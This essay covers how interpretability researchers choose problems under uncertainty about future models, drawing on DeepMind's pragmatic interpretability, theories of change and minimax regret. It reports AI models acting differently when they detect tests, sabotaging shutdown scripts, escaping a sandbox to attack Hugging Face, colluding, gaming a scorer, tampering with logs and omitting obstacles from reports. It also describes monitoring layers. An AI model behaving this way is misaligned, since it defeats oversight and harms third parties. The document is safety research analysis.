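# Choosing interpretability research problems under uncertainty about future models

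## Interpretability research and what is unknown about future models

Interpretability is the study of why AI models behave as they do. In mechanistic interpretability, its best-known branch, researchers look for the explanation in the numbers inside the model. Much of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Many of the researchers are thinking of future artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outdoes people at most intellectual work, and that might deceive the people running it. But they can only experiment on models that exist, so they choose problems on today's models and hope the results will still matter for future ones, without knowing what those models will be like or which safety plans will be in place.

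### Looking inside a model

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested it for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what its developers intend, and measured a rate of 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) attributes this result to evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. Sonnet 4.5 was much better at this than earlier models, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised a test, so the tests no longer measured alignment.

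Anthropic got around the problem by changing numbers inside the model. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. It reads text in small pieces called tokens. To produce the next token, it does one forward pass, in which the text so far is converted into long lists of numbers and a stack of layers transforms those lists by simple arithmetic into a prediction. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said in Wiblin's 2025 interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers can see all of these numbers but don't know what any of them means.

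Researchers can extract some meaning from a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations to detect a property. To detect evaluation awareness, for example, a researcher could record Sonnet 4.5's activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts from ordinary use, then train a probe to tell them apart. Running the probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

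A steering vector changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how Anthropic's researchers made their steering vector. They took the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and subtracted those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the resulting direction from the model's activations during the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

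Other tools are designed to break the activations into parts. Single neurons in a language model mostly respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. People can interpret many of these directions, which are called features. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of a feature for hedging and hesitating. Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model. An SAE might have supplied a cleaner "this is a test" direction for Sonnet 4.5, but SAEs did not beat the plain subtraction.

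Features that act on one another form a circuit. Amodei explains that when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". In a circuit for evaluation awareness, telltale details in the prompt would lead the model to recognise a test, and that recognition would lead to good behaviour. Steering worked on Sonnet 4.5 even though Anthropic's researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the steps in between.

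A language model generates one token per forward pass. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and each token becomes input to later passes. In *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, Chivers (2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad in English. An evaluation-aware model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that its situation looks like a test, and a person or another model can read this.

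Researchers can train a model to have a known property, such as a hidden goal or evaluation awareness, and check whether their methods find it. This lets them study the property without waiting for it to arise on its own. Such a model is called a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice used in biology. Its main advantage is that someone knows what the methods should find.

### What a theory of change has to get right

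A theory of change describes how a piece of research would cause a better outcome from advanced AI. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives one for work like that on Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers apply interpretability skills to concrete problems, quickly develop tools such as probes and steering vectors, and so make an immediate difference to real safety issues like hidden goals.

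A sentence that short leaves out most of what could go wrong. The DeepMind team tells a more specific story about evaluation awareness. Its broad aim is to find out how aligned future models are. Its intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, is to stop models acting differently under test. Written out, the story needs at least the following:

1. Developers test future models for misalignment before release, and act on what they find.
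2. Those models recognise tests, and behave better in them than in real use.
3. The recognition leaves a pattern in the activations that researchers can find.
4. Subtracting the pattern removes the recognition and does not itself cause bad behaviour.
5. A method that worked on Sonnet 4.5 also works on much more capable models.

Any of these can fail. A developer under competitive pressure may release the model anyway, in which case a more accurate test result changes nothing. A later model may recognise tests in a way that no single direction captures. The subtraction may also do more than suppress the model's recognition of tests. The DeepMind team points out that Sonnet 4.5 might never misbehave outside tests, and that the steering vector might contain some misalignment-related concept that produced the 8% by itself. They don't think this happened, but they consider it an important confounder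 to check. They also ask whether the model recognised a test or only a fictional scenario. If it recognised only that the scenario was fictional, success on Sonnet 4.5 is weaker evidence about a future model that also recognises realistic tests.

A story can be more likely to fail than to succeed even when every step looks likely, because the probabilities multiply. For example, someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole story 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

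### Four unknowns about future models

The steps above can fail for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

One unknown is how developers will build and train future models. Google DeepMind planned its AGI safety work on the assumption that the current paradigm would continue, which Filan (2025) discussed with Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Models can still change a good deal within that paradigm. In September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model meant it would reveal less of its "thinking". The technique is "recurrent depth", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). In November, OpenAI researchers Pachocki and colleagues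 (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architecture changes and better text prediction in the base model improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in the chain. They call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

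Evaluation awareness is a reason for modesty about predicting how future models will misbehave. People theorised about it for years, but the DeepMind team knows of only minor instances before 2025. The newest evidence concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026 and which *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, still listed as the latest frontier model in early December. According to OpenAI findings quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes another OpenAI study from November, in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex,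 OpenAI's coding agent. The gap suggests that models can often tell a test from real work, though the study counted only suspicions that the models put in writing.

Research also has to fit the safety methods that developers will use. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's monitoring system as of October 2026. Its first layer uses probes to spot patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript. Such methods can change within months. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives that incident as the reason not to rely on sandboxing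 alone, and reports that the company now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A researcher who had designed a monitor to fit OpenAI's June safeguards would have had to revise the design by autumn.

Nobody knows how long interpretability researchers have before extremely capable AI arrives. In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he thought extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Models that help build their successors could shorten the time available, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Developers could lengthen it by deliberately delaying their models, as OpenAI has done by pausing internal training and holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

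Projects differ in which of these unknowns could make them fail. A better method for reading chains of thought loses much of its value if models stop writing informative ones, even if the researcher guessed everything else correctly. A probe for deception is useful only if a developer is willing to run it and deception looks roughly the same in the activations as it did in the training examples. Complete reverse-engineering depends less on any particular kind of misbehaviour, but it needs a lot of time.

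### From complete reverse-engineering to a pragmatic approach

Interpretability researchers have long had more than one theory of change. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger describes the outlook of Olah, a founder of the field who led a team at OpenAI at the time. Olah believed that researchers could turn a network into human-readable code that would be faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. Hubinger lists four ways such understanding could help. Olah ranked highest the use of audits before deployment, so that developers could throw out a model that had learned the wrong thing and try again.

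Nanda wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) in a few hours while at Anthropic, using Hubinger's post as a source. It lists 20 main arguments, although Nanda gives the number as 19. Some are technical, such as auditing a model for deception or using interpretability tools during training. Others involve institutions, such as the argument that clear examples of models that seem aligned but are deceptive might persuade developers to slow down together. A small discussion group rated the arguments and gave the top place to interpretability as a "force-multiplier" for other alignment research. Interpretability can help that research by showing why a model gives a misaligned answer.

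The list drew objections. One commenter on the longlist thought the safety researcher Rohin Shah was more excited about using interpretability in training because the argument from coordination depended on so many things all being true. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) began as a critique of Nanda's list and grew into a much broader attack. Nanda largely sided with the replies to it. Looking back on his list, he was unsure how much researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day, but he thought it better to have several in mind than to reason backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change".

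Some researchers still hoped for complete understanding. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. In his essay, Amodei stated a less complete but still very demanding goal for Anthropic, which was to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nanda was moving away from such goals. According to Wiblin, by July 2025 he had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in the field to seeing a "high chance of medium big deal".

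His team announced its change of approach at the start of December 2025, partly because models had become more interesting to study. Researchers could now experiment on evaluation awareness, for example. The team was also disappointed with progress so far. It had spent much of 2024 improving how closely SAEs reconstructed activations, and concluded afterwards that this measure had taught it little about what SAEs could do. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long chains of thought and agents acting in complex environments. The team also thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough that it particularly valued work that would be useful in that time.

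They call the new approach pragmatic interpretability. It aims at specific safety problems and is open to any method that works. Researchers judge their work by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards the North Star. The team called ambitious interpretability, the pursuit of full or nearly full mechanistic understanding, "one bet among several", but argued that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Defenders of full understanding dispute this.

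Google DeepMind's companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, describes two ways to start a pragmatic project. A focused project starts from one theory of change and works backwards to a problem that researchers can study now, as with evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. An exploratory project starts from a robustly useful setting, an area that resembles important aspects of future models and looks valuable under several theories of change, and researchers follow their curiosity from there. The team still asks for at least one somewhat plausible story of how the exploratory work would help. A focused project has a clear target, but one wrong guess about future models can remove the reason for doing it. Exploratory work might still be useful in other ways if a guess is wrong, but researchers risk spending months on interesting work that never helps with anything.

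## What makes a research setting useful under several theories of change

Google DeepMind's interpretability team defined a robustly useful setting twice in December 2025, in slightly different ways. In its main post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team means a setting that looks good "from several perspectives, rather than just one specific theory of change". It adds that such a setting often resembles important aspects of future systems, and that interesting phenomena and useful proxy tasks are likely to turn up there. In the companion post, Google DeepMind makes the resemblance a requirement and asks for several "somewhat plausible" ways in which the work could help. Together the two versions give four conditions:

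1. The area resembles some important aspect of future models.
2. Work in it could help by several plausible routes.
3. Interesting phenomena are likely to surface there.
4. Researchers are likely to find useful proxy tasks there.

Coding agents that fake their test results are a useful setting under several theories of change. An explanation of the faking could help someone build a lie detector, audit a new model or change its training. Future models will probably write code too. The behaviour already occurs, so researchers can test their explanation by predicting which change to the prompt will stop it.

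A setting can also be a kind of method, such as comparing a model before and after some training. All four conditions are matters of degree, and the team calls the concept fairly fuzzy and subjective. The team also favours settings that few people have studied, because they have more easy discoveries left, but treats this as an extra advantage rather than part of the definition.

### Focused and exploratory projects

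A focused project keeps its theory of change fixed while the researchers look for a method. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang ran one under the supervision of the Google DeepMind team. Their North Star was to control what a model learns during fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to adjust its behaviour, even when the data contain a misleading cue. Such cues, which can include hints that the model is in training, sometimes cannot realistically be removed. As a proxy task, they took data in which every example contained the cue and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They changed datasets and tried several methods that failed, but kept the same goal. The method that eventually worked was to remove the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning.

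Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando's project, which the team also supervised, was exploratory. While using SAEs to study hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts, they stumbled on features that seemed to track whether the model had information about a given person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know when asked a simple question. This became their unplanned proxy task. The team thinks the project mattered more as evidence that SAEs can reveal unexpected things than for what it showed about hallucinations. The work was therefore useful in a different way than the researchers first intended, which is what someone who picks a robustly useful setting hopes for.

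Projects can also mix the two approaches. The team searched through transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, because anything the model learned in that training should show up in them. The two North Stars it tried were to discover strange behaviour in future models and to learn whether this kind of training causes evaluation awareness. The transcripts contained some evaluation awareness and some text that resembled frustration, including the sentence "My trust in reality is fading". The team found the work much less productive before it had a North Star. It often recommends such a tentative goal over pure curiosity, especially to people early in their careers.

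### Four theories of change

Counting the ways a setting could help requires a list of theories of change, and a Google DeepMind team describes four. The team chose theories that do not require high-confidence explanations because it thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but poor at producing complete or precise explanations.

One theory of change is to explain apparent misalignment. Suppose a model inserts a security vulnerability into important monitoring code. If the model was scheming, its developers should sound the alarm and fix the problem comprehensively. If it was confused, they should still fix it, but without panicking. Researchers can help by gathering evidence for and against each explanation. The team considers this more tractable than the related problem of proving a model aligned, and admits that it doesn't solve the harder problem of what to do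 about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving everyone. The evidence would also help people who want to slow AI development, since they need to convince others that a warning sign is real.

Interpretability can also help other safety work. Suppressing evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, keeps other people's alignment tests useful. Comparing a model before and after applying a safety technique can show the technique's inventors what it did. The team also hopes to clarify whether words such as "goal" and "belief" apply to models as much alignment reasoning assumes, and to keep chains of thought readable enough to monitor.

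A third theory of change is to prevent egregious actions by models that may be misaligned while still getting useful work from them. Probes that need little compute could detect signs of trouble, and researchers could investigate what they flag. The team thinks interpretability has only a limited advantage here. Developers can test most such safeguards end to end by measuring how well a capable model gets around them, but this is harder when a safeguard depends on a model's internals.

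Finally, researchers could use a model's internals to influence its training, as Casademunt and Juang did. The team warns that enough training pressure will defeat any such intervention. Developers would also have to change their standard training systems to use one, and they could often just get better data instead.

Most of the team's settings connect to at least two of these theories. A dash means the team names no specific route for that theory.

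| Setting | Explaining apparent misalignment | Helping other safety work | Preventing egregious actions | Influencing training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Why a model took a harmful step | Clearer ideas about model psychology | Investigating flagged behaviour | – |
| Concerning behaviour in real models | Whether a model was scheming or confused | Better auditing methods | Lie detectors | How to fix the behaviour |
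| Model psychology | Whether a model has goals of its own | Clearer targets for alignment work | – | – |
| Automating interpretability | Faster investigations | – | More ambitious schemes for catching misbehaviour | – |
| Discovering unusual behaviour | Evidence for or against alignment | Switching evaluation awareness on or off | Detecting deliberate underperformance | – |
| Extracting insights from large datasets | Evidence from agents' logs | – | Finding misbehaviour in agents' logs | – |
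| Comparing two models | What drives a behaviour | What a safety technique did | – | – |

Influencing training has by far the fewest routes. The team also lists finding good proxy tasks as a setting, and thinks it serves most theories of change because every project needs something to test its methods on.

Applied interpretability, which means building tools that people use on today's models, fits awkwardly on the list. The team would support such work even without a clear theory of change for AGI, partly because researchers get strong feedback from whether anyone uses their tools. The team also expects that a group that keeps making current models safer will probably have done something valuable by the time AGI arrives. That may be true, but it is a different argument from having several plausible routes to benefit, and it is in tension with the team's own demand for at least one plausible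 theory of change.

### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Concerning behaviour in real models has the most complete row in the table. In a well-known test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, a model solves maths problems at a command line, requesting them one at a time. The model learns that its next request will trigger a shutdown before it has finished the set, but it can find and disable the script that carries out the shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

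Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines whether Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked its own shutdown because it was trying to survive, or because its instructions conflicted and it put its assigned maths problems first. Methods that use a model's internals take a lot of resources on a model of that kind, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. Gemini appeared to treat the maths as its main goal, and it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time, and they investigated no further.

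This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive. It can't exclude a weak one, because a model with a mild tendency to preserve itself might also obey once its instructions are clear. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* thought the study missed what made the behaviour interesting, which is that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, and smarter models will recognise more of the unwanted actions that would help them. Someone with this worry would not be very reassured that Gemini was only trying to finish its maths task.

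Gemini was also one of the easier cases, since in Palisade's original experiment it complied in every test once the prompt told it to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown despite that instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes a follow-up in which Palisade told models to put the shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sabotaged the mechanism, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%.

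*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports a larger set of experiments, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. How often models obeyed depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, which fits the DeepMind team's explanation. But models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing instructions, than in the user's message. One would expect the opposite if models were only confused about priorities.

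Palisade also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the DeepMind team's clarified prompt. Google DeepMind could do little to investigate because those models are closed. It speculated that models trained for coding may tend to engage with anything that looks like a coding puzzle, including a shutdown script.

The study most directly serves the theory about explaining apparent misalignment. It also helps people who design safety tests, since it shows that conflicting instructions can produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation, and anyone deciding how to respond when a monitor flags a model for blocking a shutdown. It is much less useful for influencing training, because the researchers did not trace Gemini's behaviour to anything in its training.

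### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 the question of motive came up again, after a real attack. OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days to study the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

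The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the motive was to understand how the scorer worked. At least one agent declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues quote its reasoning, which describes another agent's activity on Hugging Face as malicious.

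The agents seem to have been pursuing something close to their assigned goal, a good score, by means that OpenAI had not permitted. This motive is neither scheming nor confusion. Rohin Shah had allowed for this possibility in his reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, where he suggested that researchers could use interpretability to find out whether a warning shot was caused by deception, a model exploiting a flaw in its goal, or a model not knowing some relevant fact. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot".

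The evidence about motive has limits. Spoofed transcripts made up 7% of those that the investigators examined, so they could not take a transcript at face value. Six days is also short for an incident with so many agents. METR has since called for much deeper investigations, which it thinks could take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions it wants answered, and between them they touch all four theories of change:

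- Did agents deceive people or collude, and would they have done worse in other circumstances? The answers would help to explain the apparent misalignment.
- Which safeguards were active at the time? Developers need to know this to prevent egregious actions.
- Can investigators trace the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs? If so, developers would know which part of the training to change.
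- Would the developer's planned countermeasures deal with the causes? This is feedback for other safety work.

Few researchers can work on an incident like this, because the company that owns the models decides who gets access. A setting can therefore be useful under every theory of change and still be a poor choice for a researcher without access. One reader of the report by Wijk and colleagues criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms for access" and wanted legislation to force companies to submit to independent investigations. The DeepMind team had a similar but smaller access problem with the Codex models.

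### The argument in four premises

The DeepMind team does not set out its case for exploring such settings as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

Premise 1: Nobody can tell today which theory of change will matter most.

Premise 2: Some settings serve several theories of change.

Premise 3: Today's most capable models resemble the first dangerous ones.

Premise 4: Exploration in these settings yields results that people can put to use.

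Conclusion: A researcher without a strong reason to back one theory of change should explore a setting that serves several.

Shah argued for the first premise in 2023. He found it very difficult to predict what interpretability researchers would be able to do after years of further work, so he didn't rely too heavily on theories of change to choose his current projects. He preferred to extend what interpretability could do and keep looking for uses. Still, researchers can make some predictions. The DeepMind team left out theories that need high-confidence explanations, and it gives interpretability only a limited role in preventing egregious actions. The argument only requires enough uncertainty that a researcher's second or third choice of theory might turn out to be the one that matters. A researcher with good reason to be more confident than that should probably run a focused project.

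The Hugging Face incident supports the claim that a setting can be useful under several theories, since METR's questions about that single event bear on all four theories. The table is weaker evidence, because thinking of a route by which research might help is much easier than showing that anyone will take it. A second route also adds less if it would fail for the same reasons as the first.

The resemblance between today's models and the first dangerous ones matters most to people who expect AGI soon. The Google DeepMind team thinks that if AGI does come soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look "similar-ish to current LLMs". It also argues that trying hard to understand the current frontier is a strategy that can adapt if a different kind of AI takes over later. This argument supports the strategy more than the findings, which could still become obsolete. The team accepts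 that someone who expects a very different kind of AI would be less enthusiastic about its approach, but says they should also be less enthusiastic about nearly all empirical safety research. The assumed resemblance needs little defence in research on agents that break into other companies' systems, because existing models have already done this.

The evidence that exploration yields usable results is encouraging but limited. Obeso and Ferrando found features that change whether a model admits ignorance, and the search through Gemini's transcripts found behaviour that nobody had specified in advance. However, the team chose these examples from projects it knew well and does not say how many explorations led nowhere. Its experience with the transcripts also suggests that researchers need at least a tentative goal as well as a good setting.

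### Do several weak routes make a strong case?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie objected to arguing from a long list of benefits. He thought interpretability researchers were trying to serve too many objectives at once and would do better to pursue each one separately. He named a more direct approach for many of the items on Nanda's list. For example, he thought testing a model's behaviour was a better basis for safety norms than interpreting its internals, and governance work was a better way to get developers to cooperate. He also wanted anyone who lists benefits to show that they outweigh the possible harms, such as discoveries that speed up AI capabilities.

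If Segerie is right about the individual items, the length of the list doesn't justify interpretability research, because even twenty ways it might help are not a reason to do it if something else would work better in every case. When a setting has several entries in the table, each should likewise count only if research in that setting is a competitive way to get the benefit.

The shutdown study supports part of Segerie's critique. He had predicted that if DeepMind ever discovered deception in a language model, it would probably do so through ordinary prompting and not through interpretability alone. The team found confusion in Gemini rather than deception, but it did so by reading the chain of thought and editing a prompt. This is less of a problem for the pragmatic approach than it would have been for earlier interpretability research, because pragmatic researchers can use any method that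 works. The more direct approach also fails in some cases. Anthropic turned to steering on Sonnet 4.5 because its behavioural tests had stopped measuring alignment.

Segerie's point about multiple objectives is weaker when several groups can use the same investigation. The researchers who went to OpenAI did not need to trade one theory of change against another to ask why the agents attacked Hugging Face. But different uses require different amounts of evidence. A plausible account of the agents' motive may be enough to warn other developers, whereas anyone who wants to change the training needs to know which runs reinforced the behaviour. A project that tries to satisfy everyone may produce an explanation too shallow for most of its intended uses. This part of his objection seems right, and it is a reason to choose a particular use once exploration has found something.

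### What the definition excludes

This definition is so loose that researchers could call almost any favourite topic robustly useful. Google DeepMind does exclude toy models, very small language models and purpose-built model organisms, which it considers too far from frontier models to explore without a convincing goal. These exclusions all rest on the requirement that a setting resemble future models. It is less obvious what the other conditions exclude.

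The team says it is "somewhat true" that SAEs are a robustly useful setting. Researchers can apply SAEs to large modern models, and a good way of breaking activations into meaningful parts could help under many theories of change. SAEs have also revealed interesting phenomena, including the features that Obeso and Ferrando found. However, the team can't see which North Star reducing an SAE's reconstruction error would serve, so it doesn't consider this a good proxy task. It is still excited about SAE research that tries to surface evidence of scheming, with proxy tasks such as finding the hidden goal in a model organism, though it notes that this area is no longer neglected.

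So whether a setting meets the definition depends on what researchers do in it. For example, the team took up SAEs because they might lead to an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made many other things in interpretability much easier. Anyone applying the definition at that point could honestly have listed several routes to benefit. But the team's work on reconstruction error did little to show whether SAEs could realistically lead to such a representation.

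The definition is therefore more useful for ruling out areas that don't resemble future models than for choosing among those that do. To choose among those, a researcher also has to name a proxy task and the North Star it would serve.

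## Hedging within one project and across the field

A researcher might do better to specialise in one theory of change, even if nobody can tell which will matter most and some settings serve several. Work that serves three theories may help less with each than work designed for one. Whether breadth is worth this loss depends partly on how uncertain the researcher is and partly on what others in the field are working on.

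### An invented example

Suppose that exactly one of three theories of change, A, B or C, will matter, and that a researcher gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A specialised project is worth 10 if its theory matters and 0 otherwise. A broad project in a robustly useful setting is worth 4 whichever theory matters. These numbers are invented.

| Project | If A matters | If B matters | If C matters | Expected value | Largest regret |
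|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-specialist | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| B-specialist | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| C-specialist | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Broad | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 6 |

The expected value of a project is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For the A-specialist it is 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 0 = 4, the same as for the broad project. Someone who considers only expected value has no reason to prefer either.

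A project's regret is how much less it is worth than the best available project, given what turns out to matter. If B matters, the best project is the B-specialist's, worth 10, so the A-specialist has a regret of 10 and the broad researcher has a regret of 6. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the broad project.

The statistician Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls this quantity "loss". If I(f; i) is the income from an act f when the world is in state i, the loss is

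L(f; i) = max I(f′; i) − I(f; i),

where the maximum covers every available act f′. Savage avoided the word "regret" because it sounded emotional and might suggest that people always learn what they lost. Interpretability researchers often won't, since they may never find out which theory of change mattered.

### Should a researcher minimise regret?

The usual argument for expected value is that it follows from modest assumptions about rational choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) credits Savage with the first proof, in 1954, that anyone who satisfies reasonable axioms must act as if maximising expected utility.

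Minimax regret ignores probabilities. Savage illustrates this with an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. He thought betting against obsolescence was plainly sound, but someone following the minimax rule would let a fair coin decide. Similarly, in the invented example, if a researcher became 90% confident in theory A, the expected value of specialising in it would be 9. The largest regret would still be 10, so the rule would still favour the broad project.

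The rule also makes a choice between two projects depend on a third that the researcher rejects. Suppose the researcher can do only the A-specialist's project or the broad one. If B or C matters, the best available value is 4, so the largest regret for the A-specialist's project is 4. The broad project's largest regret is still 6, so the researcher chooses the A-specialist's project. If the B-specialist's project is also possible, the largest regret for the A-specialist's project rises to 10, while the broad project's stays at 6, so the researcher chooses the broad project. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

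*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defends minimax regret against this objection. When the rule picks a single option, that option is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. The broad project is undominated because each specialised project does worse than it under two of the three theories. But the specialised projects are also undominated, so this property doesn't help a researcher choose among the projects.

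Savage thought minimax regret was acceptable when the largest possible loss was quite small compared with what other serious options might lose. A largest regret of 6 is not small next to 10. If the broad project were worth 8 in every case, its regret would be only 2 and the rule would be persuasive, but the project would then also be clearly better on expected value. By 1971, in the preface to the second edition, Savage counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. For a single researcher, regret seems most useful as a tie-breaker when expected values are close and the probabilities are little more than guesses.

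These probabilities will usually be guesses. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises policy analysts for "incredible certitude", the habit of making exact predictions from assumptions they can't support. He recommends reporting the range of results that credible assumptions allow. If a researcher could only place the probability of A between 0.3 and 0.5, the A-specialist's expected value would lie between 3 and 5, which could be lower or higher than the broad project's. If all three theories are equally likely, each specialised project has an expected value of 3.33, which is lower than the broad project's. With these values, specialising has the higher expected value only if the researcher gives one theory a probability above 40%.

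### Theories that share an assumption

The example so far has been too generous to the broad project because it assumes the project is always worth 4. Suppose there is a 30% chance that its setting does not resemble future models in the way that matters, making the work worthless. Its expected value then falls to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Having three theories of change offers no protection against this failure, because the failure removes the project's value under A, B and C at once.

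Whether the researcher should now specialise depends on whether the A-specialist project relies on the same resemblance. If it does, its expected value also falls to 2.8 and it remains tied with the broad project. If it would still work without the resemblance, its expected value stays at 4, above the broad project's 2.8. The broad project also loses its advantage on regret, since it may now produce nothing when a specialist project would have produced 10.

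Counting a project's routes to benefit makes it easy to underestimate the risk that they all fail together. Suppose a project has three routes, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three routes fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If all three would fail for the same reason, the probability is 30%, the same as with one route.

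A project can have several theories of change that all depend on the same assumption about future models. For example, someone studying chains of thought in reasoning models might hope to explain harmful steps, investigate flagged behaviour and clarify whether models have goals. All three become harder if models stop reasoning in readable text. A researcher with several theories of change should therefore check whether a single discovery about future models would defeat both theories in any pair, because two theories that pass this check are worth more than five that all depend on readable reasoning.

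Google DeepMind makes a similar point about tools, calling interpretability methods "decorrelated" from other safety methods. For example, developers can respond to evaluation awareness by making their tests more realistic, but this stops working once models can recognise even the realistic tests. Steering, an interpretability method, has different weaknesses, such as side effects on behaviour. A team that uses both has some protection if either fails.

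### Three researchers

A lone researcher can hedge only within a project, whereas three researchers can each work on a different theory. The result depends on how much their projects overlap. In the table below, "overlapping" means that when several projects help with the theory that matters, the most valuable one counts in full, the second for half and the third for a quarter.

| Team | If A matters | If B matters | If C matters | Expected value |
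|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist per theory | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three broad projects, values add | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three broad projects, overlapping | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Three A-specialists, overlapping | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A-specialist, B-specialist and one broad project, overlapping | 12 | 12 | 4 | 10 |

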